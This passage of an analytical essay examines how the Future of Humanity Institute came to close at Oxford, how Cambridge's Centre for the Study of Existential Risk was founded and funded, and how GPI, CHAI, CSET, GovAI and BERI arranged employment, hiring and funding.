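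University rules could also stop a project that already had a funder. In 2020 Jan Kulveit led a project at FHI that forecast the spread of COVID-19, and he wanted to extend it to cover the whole world and warn of a possible second wave. Ough reports that a donor offered the money, but the extension never happened. The university found the donation too difficult to accept, partly because the project would have hired outside software engineers.

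According to Ough, FHI had become larger than the philosophy faculty that housed it. The faculty had hired mainly to replace retiring lecturers, so it would have had little reason to build an office to handle so many contracts and grants, particularly if FHI's funding might disappear in three years.

### Research scholars and short contracts

Many people applied for jobs at FHI, but its senior staff often found them too narrowly focused. In 2018 the institute started the Research Scholars Programme to train its own researchers. The programme's director, the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, explained in *AMA*, a 2020 online question session, that it gave junior researchers two years to explore questions or study one in depth. FHI also began to fund doctoral students across the university in 2018.

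The Research Scholars Programme had taken 19 scholars by August 2020 and was recruiting a third group, according to *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like*. This collection of comments covers about 11 of the 19, and its compiler, the programme's project manager, warned that it was probably not representative. FHI's *Next steps for departing research scholars* reports on the first ten to leave. Ashwin Acharya went to a research post at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Carina Prunkl to a fellowship at Oxford's new Institute for Ethics in AI. Cassidy Nelson stayed at FHI as acting co-leader of its biotechnology team.

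These are good outcomes, but it is unclear whether they would have happened without the programme. FHI had picked the scholars from a large pool of candidates because they were promising, and Prunkl might have found a fellowship in AI ethics anyway.

Most jobs at FHI were also short-term. Sandberg recommends renewable contracts of two or three years, because the university made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone and FHI wanted to take chances on unusual people. He thinks FHI offered an extension to "maybe about 30%" of those it hired. This figure is from memory and doesn't show how many of the others wanted to stay.

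Renewing few contracts creates a lot of work for whoever handles appointments. For example, if an institute has 40 staff on three-year contracts and extends 30% of them once, for another three years, the average stay is 3.9 years and the institute must hire about ten people a year to stay the same size. If it extended 80%, it would need to hire only seven or eight. FHI's policy helped it find the right people, but it also used up scarce hiring capacity.

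The same policy made the institute very vulnerable to a hiring freeze. In this example, about nine of the 40 would remain after three years without new appointments. An institute with permanent staff could have survived a freeze that long much better.

Sandberg says the short contracts selected for people who loved the work rather than careerists. They would also have selected for people who could accept job insecurity. A professor with a permanent post elsewhere, or a researcher with children to support, might love the subject just as much and still turn down a two-year job. FHI needed experienced supervisors, who are the people most likely to have something to lose by moving.

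### The freeze and the closure

Ough reports that from late 2020 FHI could no longer take on new staff or research scholars. It also faced a fundraising freeze. Sandberg says the faculty imposed both restrictions, while Ough attributes the hiring freeze to the university. Every former employee Ough interviewed believed the measures were meant to throttle the institute.

Ough mentions occasional negotiated appointments despite the freeze. Open Philanthropy lists a 2021 grant of $3,121,861 for the Research Scholars Programme, though the listing does not prove that the faculty let FHI use the money. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute* records another $400,000 from Open Philanthropy in November 2021 for the institute's administration, paid through a charity outside the university. This looks like a way round the freeze, although the entry gives no reason for the arrangement. The EA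 Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute* puts Open Philanthropy's total support at more than $20 million by July 2022, so a shortage of donors did not cause the decline.

FHI sought more freedom by asking Open Philanthropy to raise the matter with the vice-chancellor, and its staff told Ough that Oxford took this badly. In 2021 FHI's largest team left to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Cotton-Barratt resigned that August. His letter praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised him for delegating badly, communicating little with staff and putting his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. Somebody passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom considered it well meant, but told Ough that it "set us back administratively by about a year".

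Tanya Singh, who had held several of FHI's senior operations jobs, left in June 2022. By then the institute had shrunk to its 2017 size. The faculty lent it a part-time administrator, who covered only a fraction of Singh's hours.

Two scandals followed. FHI had close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was one of the movement's biggest donors. His business collapsed in autumn 2022 and turned out to have defrauded its customers. On 9 January 2023, Bostrom published an email he had written in 1996 and apologised for it, because he had learned that a critic was about to release it. In it he had asserted that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur when describing how he expected others to hear the remark.

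The university suspended Bostrom and barred him from contacting his colleagues while it investigated. In August 2023 the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he returned to work. Late that year the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, learned in March 2024 that the institute would close, from an IT worker who had come to deal with his computer. The institute closed on 16 April.

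FHI's senior staff had discussed alternatives: handing management to a chief executive while Bostrom kept control of research, joining an Oxford college, moving to the physics department, and leaving the university. They were reluctant to leave because they valued the connection with Oxford. Ough reports that some suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the move to physics, but does not confirm it.

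### Why did it close?

Oxford has said very little about why it closed FHI. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, published in the student newspaper Cherwell, includes a different statement, in which the university called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers for an important contribution. Neither statement gives a reason. When Ough sent detailed questions, the university repeated the first statement, and the faculty had published no explanation by the time his article appeared in November 2024.

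Bostrom told Ough that the university had privately explained that it did not have the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. He said he had asked whether the 1996 email played any part and was told it had not. Ough adds that Oxford has not contradicted this account. However, the account comes only from Bostrom, who would naturally prefer an administrative explanation to one about his own conduct.

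The dates support him on the freeze, which began more than two years before the email became public and about two years before Bankman-Fried's fall. The scandals could have influenced the decision not to renew the contracts in late 2023, which came within months of Bostrom's return. Even if they played no direct part, they made a rescue harder. The director was suspended for months when the institute most needed someone to negotiate for it, and another department would have had an extra reason to hesitate before taking FHI in.

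Bureaucracy is most convincing as an explanation for the early events. The faculty was already struggling to process appointments before the freeze, and a faculty that could not keep up might reasonably have stopped FHI from raising money for more posts. The explanation is less convincing for 2023, when FHI was much smaller and needed far fewer appointments. FHI had by then lost most of its own administrators, which could have meant more work for the faculty per researcher, but the freeze was partly responsible for that loss.

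The pandemic may have contributed to the restrictions in 2020, when many universities stopped hiring to save money. But it would not explain why FHI had to stop raising money from outside donors, or why the restrictions lasted into 2022.

Sandberg admits that FHI did not invest enough in university politics and made several serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of Oxford. Other former staff were harsher. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an administrator at FHI in its earlier years, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Ough heard of minor lapses of the kind an overworked office tends to remember, such as staff travelling without risk assessments and FHI forgetting to cancel a SIM card it had bought for a guest, which left the faculty with the monthly bill.

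Ó hÉigeartaigh was describing a period well before the freeze, so poor relations had existed for years without stopping the institute from hiring. Something else must have changed. One possibility is the institute's growth, because a careless group of 40 causes a faculty much more trouble than a careless group of four. Another is the change in faculty leadership. Several former staff told Ough that relations worsened after a new faculty chair arrived in 2018. Both changes came at about the same time as the large grant, so their effects are difficult to separate.

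FHI's internal structure also failed to keep up with its growth. Sandberg says the institute kept its informal habits for too long, and Cotton-Barratt writes in his letter that the director found it hard to delegate. The consequences were clearest in 2023, when FHI's staff asked the university about their future and it refused to discuss the matter with anyone except the director, whom it had suspended. With an established deputy, FHI would at least have had someone else to put forward.

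The faculty's bureaucracy alone was probably not enough to close a centre, since the Global Priorities Institute dealt with the same faculty and was still operating when FHI closed, although it shut the following year. Ough describes that institute as less eccentric than FHI and easier for other academics to understand. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued widely cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. Philosophers who saw little merit in FHI's work would have had less reason to put up with the trouble the centre caused.

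The most likely explanation on this evidence is that rapid growth made a poor relationship more of a burden to the faculty, which responded by stopping further growth. FHI's short contracts made the freeze far more damaging than it would have been for a department with permanent staff. The faculty's records from 2020 could disprove this, for instance by revealing an early worry about Bostrom's reputation or a financial dispute that nobody at FHI has mentioned.

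### Sandberg's advice

Sandberg's main lesson from FHI's successes is that long-term funding with few conditions on topic is worth more than a large amount of money. FHI's history partly supports this. The Martin School's £1.3 million, spread over several years, supported the institute through the period of the 2008 conference, while much of the far larger 2018 award went unused. But the small grants also forced FHI to take on work it cared less about, and the later money paid for its AI governance and biosecurity teams. The problem with the 2018 award was that FHI's host could not hire as fast as the donors expected.

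His advice on stability is in tension with his advice on contracts. He wants researchers to stay with neglected subjects for a long time, yet by his own estimate FHI offered an extension to fewer than a third of the people it hired. An institute can follow both pieces of advice if a few senior people stay while junior staff come and go. FHI worked roughly this way, which left it heavily dependent on Bostrom and a handful of colleagues.

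Sandberg also advises a centre to hire administrators who understand its aims, and to find people who can explain it to the rest of the university. FHI had the first kind. Singh sometimes worked 22-hour days, and many of the best administrators also joined in the research. Their devotion may have hidden how badly the arrangement was working, since a centre that needs someone to work 22-hour days to stay open will be in trouble when that person leaves.

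He is less sure that anyone could copy FHI. A colleague he quotes attributes its success to rare people and a particular intellectual culture, and doubts that an administrator could reproduce it from an organisational plan. This may be true of the research, but the administrative problems were more ordinary. Before accepting a grant mainly for new posts, a centre can ask its host how many people it can appoint each year and, if that is too few, ask the donor to pay for more administrators.

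## Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) had eminent founders and plenty of publicity for almost three years before it had any researchers. Like FHI in its early years, it was short of money, but its founders could bring senior scientists and officials to a meeting before it could pay any full-time staff.

### What the founders brought

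In 2011 Huw Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Price (2013) writes in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving artificial intelligence as from cancer or heart disease. Price held the Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy at Cambridge and had previously run a research centre in Sydney. He introduced Tallinn to Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, and the three agreed to set up a centre.

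Price took the lead in setting up the centre, and Tallinn gave the first £60,000. Tallinn's career also made his warnings about AI harder to dismiss, and Price told the University of Cambridge that he was intrigued to hear them from someone who knew the industry so well. Rees had access to scientists and officials, and by 2014 he was arranging two workshops for them on the dangers of new technologies.

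Price said he wanted Cambridge to give the subject "academic respectability". He thought it would be dangerous if serious scholars avoided studying extinction risks because they sounded too much like science fiction. A sceptic could reply that a subject should earn respectability through good research, and that CSER was asking for it in advance. Price answered that the risks needed investigating because nobody yet knew how large they were, which is a fair case for starting a centre.

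### Three years without researchers

All three founders had other full-time jobs, so much of the work fell to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was still managing projects at FHI. *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014) reports that he was then increasing his time on CSER from 30% to 80%. An administrator at CRASSH, the Cambridge humanities centre that hosted CSER, helped for a small part of the week. Nick Beckstead, who also worked at FHI, warns that he may have asked both centres easy questions.

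CSER had narrowly missed a large grant from the European Research Council. That left Tallinn's gift, some of it already spent, and another £24,000 that went towards Ó hÉigeartaigh's time. The centre had also been promised £50,000 a year, expected to last three years, but a postdoctoral researcher would cost about £20,000 a year more than that, so it could not use the £150,000 to hire one until it had raised another £60,000. FHI's costs at the time help explain the gap. A researcher's salary, pension, rent and other essentials came to about £55,000 a year, and travel, events and a share of administration and supervision raised this to £77,000.

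Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that CSER was missing opportunities because nobody had time to pursue them. He thought an assistant project manager, costing £25,000 to £35,000 for a year, would make an outsized difference. CSER was borrowing its manager from FHI, which he also described as short of managers and administrators. This sharing makes it difficult to divide the credit between the two centres. Ó hÉigeartaigh counted the new centre at Cambridge among the results of FHI's work to make existential risk a legitimate subject, and if he was right, FHI deserves some of the credit for what CSER did later.

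Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh became CSER's executive director in October 2014 but kept a post at FHI until the following April, according to his CV. The centre's main grants arrived in 2015. Shahar Avin, a philosopher of science, joined from Google that September as the first researcher, and by August 2016 the centre had eight researchers, according to CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016). This rapid growth suggests that money had been the main obstacle, and that Cambridge could process appointments quickly enough for a centre of this size.

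The new researchers mostly came from universities. In CSER's autumn 2015 recruitment notice, Ó hÉigeartaigh explained that the centre expected to hire mainly people with doctorates because it was building an academic reputation inside a traditional university. Being at Cambridge also let CSER draw on the university's professors for supervision without paying their salaries. Bonnie Wintle came to work on horizon-scanning with Bill Sutherland's group, and Simon Beard worked on population ethics with the economist Partha Dasgupta.

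CSER could not borrow managers so easily. In 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh called the vacancy for an academic project manager the centre's biggest bottleneck, and a year later CSER was still "heavily ops-constrained", meaning short of staff for management, communications, fundraising and administration. The obstacle was its funders, since most of its grants did not allow it to hire for such roles, whereas at FHI the obstacle was later the host faculty.

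### The Leverhulme Centre

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence began as a side project of CSER. Ó hÉigeartaigh announced it online in December 2015, under the username Sean_o_h, with branches led by Nick Bostrom at Oxford, Stuart Russell at Berkeley and Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London. The centre was due to launch in October 2016 and to recruit five postdoctoral researchers in Cambridge.

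The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, also at Cambridge, had a ten-year grant, while CSER's funding was due to run out in September 2018. Price became academic director of both centres, and some researchers worked for both, including Jess Whittlestone, who studied the ethics and policy of AI. Researchers whose CSER contracts were ending could now hope to find another job in the same city, with many of the same colleagues.

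The new centre studied both the present and distant effects of AI, which gave academics who doubted the talk of extinction a way to work with CSER's staff. In 2019 Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* against dividing researchers into near-term and long-term camps. But the money was for AI research and did little for colleagues who worked on pandemics or volcanoes. The Leverhulme Trust might also have paid for an AI centre somewhere without CSER, since interest in the subject was growing quickly. CSER more clearly influenced where the centre was based and who ran it.

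### How the workshops worked

CSER's workshops usually began with a question that no single discipline could answer. In April 2019, for example, Avin and his co-organisers invited specialists in AI, security and policy to spend two days on how AI developers could earn outsiders' trust (CSER, 2019). The participants were to review existing ways of building trust and draft a research agenda for designing new ones. Organisers of other workshops turned the discussions into journal papers or edited books.

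For questions with too little data, CSER also used structured expert elicitation, a formal way of collecting specialists' judgements. Wintle co-wrote several papers on a version called IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first researches the question and answers it alone. The group then compares the answers and discusses the reasons for them. Afterwards, everyone answers again in private, and the organisers combine these second answers.

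Suppose five specialists estimate the chance that amateurs will be able to afford a certain gene-editing tool within ten years, and first answer 5%, 10%, 10%, 15% and 60%. The average is 20%, which doesn't show that one specialist disagrees sharply with the rest. That specialist may know about a new supplier, in which case the others should raise their estimates. If the specialist misread the question, discussion will probably lead them to lower their own.

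Having participants answer alone first prevents a famous participant from influencing the others, which is a real danger when one of the hosts is the Astronomer Royal. But if the organisers invite only people who already worry about a risk, the average estimate will be high however carefully they collect the answers. Wintle and her co-authors also studied giving more weight to experts who perform well. This is possible for questions whose answers eventually become known, but not for human extinction, which nobody has a track record of predicting.

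The University of Cambridge's *Existential risk*, an account of the centre's impact, credits this method with producing *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The 2018 report surveys ways people could use AI to threaten security and proposes countermeasures. The subject suited a workshop because AI researchers may not know how a criminal would use a system, and security specialists may not know what the system can do.

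The university says the same method helped Dasgupta, who chaired CSER's management board, to organise a workshop at the Vatican on the ethics of climate change. CSER mentions a workshop he co-organised with the Pontifical Academy of Sciences in 2017, which led to the book *Biological Extinction*. These may have been different meetings, but if they were the same one, the university has described its subject loosely. Few research centres could have had the Vatican as a host, though the invitation may have had more to do with Dasgupta's standing than with CSER's.

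Publishing was slow. Books from a 2016 workshop on the Fukushima nuclear accident and from the 2017 workshop were both due in 2019. A researcher on a three-year contract could organise a workshop in the first year and be looking for another job before the book came out.

### The first Cambridge conference

The best evidence of CSER's ability to bring people together comes from its first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk. CSER's *CCCR 2016* lists speakers including Claire Craig of the Royal Society, Peter Kareiva, who directed an environmental institute in Los Angeles, and an executive from the insurance broker Willis Towers Watson. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, which paid for much of CSER's early research, supported the conference, and the Future of Life Institute provided an additional grant.

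Many of the speakers' papers then appeared in the 2018 special issue of *Futures* that Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh introduced. Craig wrote about how governments handle extreme risks, and Kareiva and Valerie Carranza wrote about ecosystem collapse. Only two of the issue's 14 papers have an author from the research team that CSER listed in 2016, so the centre had reached beyond its own staff.

It is harder to tell whether the conference changed what these people worked on. Kareiva already studied the environment and might have written a similar paper for another journal. The authors' publications over the next five years would be a better test. If most never returned to existential risk, the conference gave them an audience but did not bring them into the field.

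The conference was part of a project based on CSER's hypothesis that studying these risks collaboratively "within one centre" would lead to new insights. Testing this would require a comparison, for example with similar specialists who worked on the same risks in their own departments. CSER's project page instead lists many papers, talks and books. Many are by people at other institutions, including a Korean study from the special issue on how cities cope with climate change. The list is good evidence that CSER worked with a wide range of people, but it does not show which insights depended on having a centre.

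In March 2017 Ó hÉigeartaigh gave the opening lecture to specialists in risk analysis at a colloquium at the University of California, Los Angeles. The lecture, *The State of Research in Existential Risk*, described recent progress around the world and explained why, according to CSER, risks of this size challenge traditional risk analysis. One reason is that technology and society affect each other in complicated ways, so the threats can change quickly and are hard to predict. He and Currie later cited the lecture for this point.

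In 2018, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the field had studied sudden disasters such as asteroid strikes much more than slow declines or chains of failures. They also thought it needed closer links with established researchers on particular hazards and still had a lot to learn about working with officials and technology companies. These are mostly gaps in knowledge and contacts, whereas Ó hÉigeartaigh, as a director, had been more worried about the lack of a project manager.

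### Claims about policy

In one of the special issue's papers, Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan recommended an all-party parliamentary group for future generations, which they launched in January 2018. Such groups are informal associations of MPs and peers who share an interest. They can hold events and publish reports but cannot make law.

Successive accounts gave CSER a larger part in founding the group. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh say that the paper's authors launched it. In 2019 CSER told its management board that Cambridge students had set it up, with CSER researchers as their mentors. By early 2020 CSER described the group as one that "CSER founded" (CSER 2020), and the University of Cambridge credits the centre's team with creating it.

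The earlier accounts are more specific and easier to believe. The mentoring may still have been important, since without it students might not have known how to approach Parliament or might have chosen another cause. The three founders are best placed to say whether they would have done it without CSER.

The university also credits CSER with inspiring a campaign for a Future Generations Bill. The Big Issue Group, the office of the peer Lord Bird and the parliamentary group organised the campaign's launch in Parliament in February 2020. CSER says its research was the basis for the campaign, and the parliamentary group advised on drafting the bill. Some influence is plausible, but launching a campaign is much easier than passing a law, and several organisations were involved.

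In its 2019 report to the board, CSER listed several other successes that may have had other causes:

| What CSER reported | What is on record | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to a United Nations panel on digital cooperation | The panel chose the advice, by CSER and FHI researchers, as one of five to highlight from over 150 submissions | The panel noticed the advice but may not have followed it |
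| Influence on the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI | Haydn Belfield and Avin commented on the draft, drawing on *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* | Others may have made the same points |
| A contribution to reviews of business-school rankings | The Financial Times announced a review of its methods four days after Ellen Quigley published a report on rankings | Four days is a short time in which to decide on a review |
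| Dasgupta's appointment to lead a British review of the economics of biodiversity | The Chancellor announced the appointment | Dasgupta was already an eminent economist |

The United Nations example is the strongest, because an outside body compared CSER's advice with many alternatives and selected it. For the European guidelines, one could compare the draft with the final text and look for changes that few commenters besides CSER had suggested. The university's broader claim, that CSER changed international norms on publishing AI research, would need evidence from the laboratories and journals that changed their practice, ideally documents they wrote at the time.

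### Money and permanence

In an early job advertisement, CSER said it hoped to become a "permanent world-class research centre". It has since survived two dates on which much of its funding was due to end, the first in September 2018. A five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, with matching gifts from other donors, then helped support its research from 2019 to 2024, and in early 2020 it was recruiting for up to four research posts funded until August 2024. CSER outlasted that date too, which suggests it is good at raising money, although the new money also came with an end date.

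Its leadership has also depended on grants. The Future of Life Institute funded a full five-year director's post, which Matthew Connelly was due to take up in July 2023. The centre's supporters say that CSER could not have recruited a director without the institute's help, in the project summary for a further $1 million grant, published in the Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023). A grant summary may flatter the funder, but Ó hÉigeartaigh had already expected in 2014 that a full-time director would be hard to find.

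S. M. Amadae became director in March 2025, no more than 20 months after Connelly was due to start. She is a tenured political scientist at the University of Helsinki, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. Her tenure gives her some security, but it doesn't commit Cambridge to paying for a director after the current funding ends.

CSER has become more established within the university. In November 2023 it joined the Leverhulme Centre and the Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence in the new Institute for Technology and Humanity (CSER's *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023)). The institute described itself as a home for all three centres and a way to encourage joint work. It also gives them a shared administration. In June 2026 the university advertised for a permanent, full-time institute manager at a salary of £47,389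 to £59,966 (University of Cambridge's *Institute Manager* (2026)), whereas ten years earlier most of CSER's grants would not have paid for a manager.

The research jobs look less secure. A staff list kept by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy includes one assistant professor, Charlotte Hammer, who works on health security. Assistant professorships often lead to permanent posts, but most of the other researchers listed are research associates or senior research associates, who usually have fixed-term contracts. The list is undated and leaves out Amadae, so it does not reliably show how many people worked at CSER in 2026.

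The master's degree that began in 2025 gives the centre another source of support, because it brings in fees that do not stop when a particular grant ends. Fee income can fall if fewer students apply, and how much it helps CSER depends on how the university divides it. Teaching about 30 students also takes time that researchers might have spent on their own work or on grant applications.

CSER is probably less vulnerable than a centre funded only by grants. If Cambridge stopped it from hiring for three years, as happened to FHI, the institute manager and any permanent lecturers would remain, and the university would still need people to teach the students it had admitted. Many of the research associates would leave as their contracts ended, so CSER might survive mainly as a teaching centre. Belonging to an institute also carries a risk, because a dispute or budget cut there could affect all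 three centres at once.

The PhD programme planned for autumn 2027 should strengthen CSER's position further. A doctorate usually takes three or four years, so Cambridge would be committed to supervising the first students until at least 2030.

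## Other ways of housing a centre, compared

CSER and FHI both relied on a university to employ their staff. CSER has begun to gain permanent posts this way, while FHI lost most of its researchers to a hiring freeze. Other groups in the field divided responsibility for employing, hiring and paying people differently. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was an Oxford institute that tried to interest mainstream academics in its questions. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is built around professors, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) belongs to Georgetown's long-established school of international affairs. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a spin-out, a group that left its university to become an independent organisation. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a charity that hires staff and buys services for research groups that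 stay in their universities.

| | Who employs the staff | Who controls hiring | Who pays | What survives the loss of a grant or director |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPI | Oxford, though some senior economists kept posts elsewhere | Oxford, through the Faculty of Philosophy | Donors, including Open Philanthropy | It outlasted its first director but closed in 2025 |
| CHAI | Universities employ the professors; BERI has employed some researchers | The universities, or BERI for its own hires | Universities pay for the professorships, mainly donors for the rest | The professorships |
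| CSET | Georgetown | Georgetown | Mainly Open Philanthropy | It outlasted its founding director and was still active in 2026 |
| GovAI | GovAI | GovAI, under its own board | Donors | It outlasted its founding director, but has no host to fall back on |
| University group helped by BERI | The university employs the professor, BERI the extra staff | BERI, for the staff it employs | Donors to BERI, for the extra staff | The professor's post |

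### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) wanted more academics to work on how to do the most good, so it needed academic journals to accept its papers. Its staff published in *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*, which any philosophy department would recognise. Some of their papers criticised arguments that the field relies on. GPI lists one by David Thorstad, in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, that challenges the idea that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. Such work helps answer the suspicion that a donor-funded centre exists to supply its donors with arguments.

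In economics, GPI relied more on people employed by other universities. Its publication list includes papers in *Econometrica* and the *American Economic Review*, but research affiliates wrote them and might well have written much the same papers without GPI. Even Eva Vivalt, who succeeded founding director Hilary Greaves, was on leave from the University of Toronto and planned to return there each autumn to teach. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, she mentions one colleague on leave from Exeter and another visiting from Warwick.

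These loans partly solved a problem FHI had with its short contracts. Experienced economists could work at GPI for a few years without giving up their permanent jobs. But because they had jobs to go back to, GPI could expect to replace its senior people regularly. Vivalt wanted GPI to do more empirical research, expand into psychology and build a larger network of economists, all of which would take years.

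The institute's predoctoral programme in economics was its clearest attempt to place people in ordinary academic careers. GPI lists 14 placements, including two each at Chicago and the London School of Economics and others at Stanford, Columbia and Zurich. These are excellent destinations, but GPI does not say how many people took part or where similar applicants went. The research topics the students later choose would be a better measure of GPI's influence, but most have probably not had time to choose them.

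GPI ran 20 workshops, nearly three a year, and lectures named after the philosopher Derek Parfit and the economist Tony Atkinson. This work required administrators as well as researchers. After February 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling £2,395,000 for GPI's operational costs. The money went partly to Oxford and partly through the Effective Ventures Foundation, a charity outside the university. FHI, which dealt with the same faculty, had also received money for administration through an outside charity. Open Philanthropy did not explain in its short notice why GPI used one.

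GPI closed at the end of July 2025. The history on its website gives no reason, so the closure is poor evidence for any theory about hosts or funding. Its papers and research agendas remain online, and former staff and students can continue the work in other departments. GPI trained people for mainstream careers partly to make this possible, but nobody now has the job of bringing them together.

### Professors and a policy school

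CHAI's leaders would keep their professorships if every donor withdrew, but the centre has needed help to employ other people. In November 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $705,000 over two years to BERI for its work with CHAI, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)*. The grant included a year's support for machine-learning researchers whom BERI had hired, so some of the centre's researchers were paid with short-term money from outside the university.

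Relying on professors also ties a centre to their interests and time. A professor has to teach, and can drop a subject for a more promising one. When she retires, her department may give the post to somebody in another field. A centre with several professors is safer than one with a single professor, though all of them need to stay interested.

CSET began with far more money and did not have to wait for professors. Open Philanthropy gave it a $55 million launch grant in January 2019. Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* described the plan as combining technical expertise with the university's existing contacts in security policy. The founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the American intelligence community's research agency. His team included a former CIA analyst, a former appeals-court judge and Ben Buchanan, who already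 taught at Georgetown.

Open Philanthropy thought officials would face growing demands to act on AI and would need good advice. It also said the grant could fail because the risks of advanced AI were speculative and poorly understood, so useful advice might not yet be possible. Another risk it identified was that CSET might encourage harmful early regulation by drawing attention to AI and security. The funder considered Matheny so important that it said it would have to reconsider its support if he left.

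Dewey Murdick, CSET's founding director of data science, had succeeded Matheny by the time of the centre's largest later grant. Open Philanthropy lists awards of $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million that August, so CSET kept its main funder after the change of leader. Helen Toner, who later became interim executive director, had also been in the founding team, so Matheny had evidently hired people who could take over. Toner had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, which may have made it easier for the funder to trust the centre after Matheny left, but also made the two organisations less independent of each other.

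Long grants gave CSET unusual freedom. Murdick said its researchers could pursue the most important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables. CSET counted more than 120 reports in its first few years, and former staff had gone to the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress. CSET can reasonably call this a success, since training people for policy jobs was one of its goals. But several of the founders had come from government, and some of the people a centre recruits from government will return there whatever they learn at the centre.

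Within about three years, CSET became larger than FHI had ever been. Rapid growth therefore need not destroy a centre's relationship with its host, which matters for explaining why FHI failed. The dean of Georgetown's foreign-service school said CSET helped to fulfil the school's historic mission. Praise is expected in such an announcement, but the claim is plausible because the school already studied security. FHI's host at Oxford, by contrast, was a philosophy faculty that had to appoint biologists and computer scientists.

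CSET still relied on funders outside the university after the 2021 grant. It has outlasted the period that grant covered, but that doesn't mean Georgetown has agreed to fund it permanently.

### Leaving the university

GovAI began as a research group at Yale in 2016 and a programme at FHI in 2017, and took its present name in 2018. In 2021 its director, Allan Dafoe, had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind, the AI company owned by Google's parent. GovAI explained that it decided to become a non-profit because Oxford would not let him hold both positions, and its status as an Oxford centre depended on his appointment. It added that it had already considered the move, particularly because a non-profit would have much lower administrative overhead, and that most of its members worked outside Oxford anyway.

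Sandberg says instead that the team left to escape the Faculty of Philosophy's bureaucratic restrictions. Both explanations can be true, since Dafoe's job offer accounts for the timing and the restrictions would have made leaving more attractive. GovAI had reason to be tactful in 2021, because several people who hoped to join the new organisation still needed the university's approval. Sandberg was writing as the faculty closed his institute, which gave him reason to emphasise the faculty's part. Deciding between the explanations would require knowing whether GovAI would have stayed if Oxford had allowed the dual appointment.

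Leaving took several years. When GovAI relaunched, it was in the same Oxford building as FHI and GPI, and its acting director, Ben Garfinkel, was still an FHI research fellow. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in the same building, provided what GovAI called temporary fiscal sponsorship. In fiscal sponsorship, an established charity receives and accounts for money on behalf of a project that cannot yet do so itself. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes 2025 as the organisation's first full year of independence, which suggests that it depended on another charity for about three years.

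GovAI grew quickly once it had its own administration. It relaunched with a core team of ten, some of whom had other jobs, then grew from about 30 full-time staff at the start of 2025 to 40 at the end. It spent $11.9 million that year, almost twice as much as in 2024. It also moved its main office to London. FHI's freeze lasted through the early part of this period and would probably have shrunk a team on short FHI contracts, so GovAI almost certainly gained by leaving when it did.

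Independence gave GovAI control of its administration, but it also had to do all the work itself. In 2025 its research team grew from 11 to 17, and it named 11 new operations staff, including two hiring specialists, an office manager and a lawyer. About a fifth of its $11.9 million spending, roughly $2.4 million, went on facilities and equipment, including the one-off cost of fitting out the London office. In a university, the overhead on a grant helps pay for such things. A group of five that left a university would have needed many of the same services without a budget that size to spread the cost over.

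GovAI also had to write rules that a university would have supplied. When it announced that Dafoe would co-lead the organisation from DeepMind, a commenter on the EA Forum pointed out that an employee of an AI company would be helping to direct research that included ways for governments to control such companies. GovAI replied that staff with a clear conflict would withdraw from the relevant decisions, and that it wanted a board without a majority from industry, policy or academia. It later published a conflict-of-interest policy and said it did not accept money from private companies. By the relaunch, Dafoe had become president, an advisory position. These precautions were sensible, but Oxford's refusal had removed the problem altogether.

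### Hiring through an outside charity

A research group can get some of the benefits of independence without leaving its university. Suppose a professor wants an engineer for six months and a donor has agreed to pay. To employ the engineer through the university, she may need her department to approve a post, the grants office to accept the money and the personnel office to issue a contract. If she works with BERI, the donor can give the money to BERI, which signs a contract with the engineer and handles pay and tax. The engineer can then work with her group without a university appointment.

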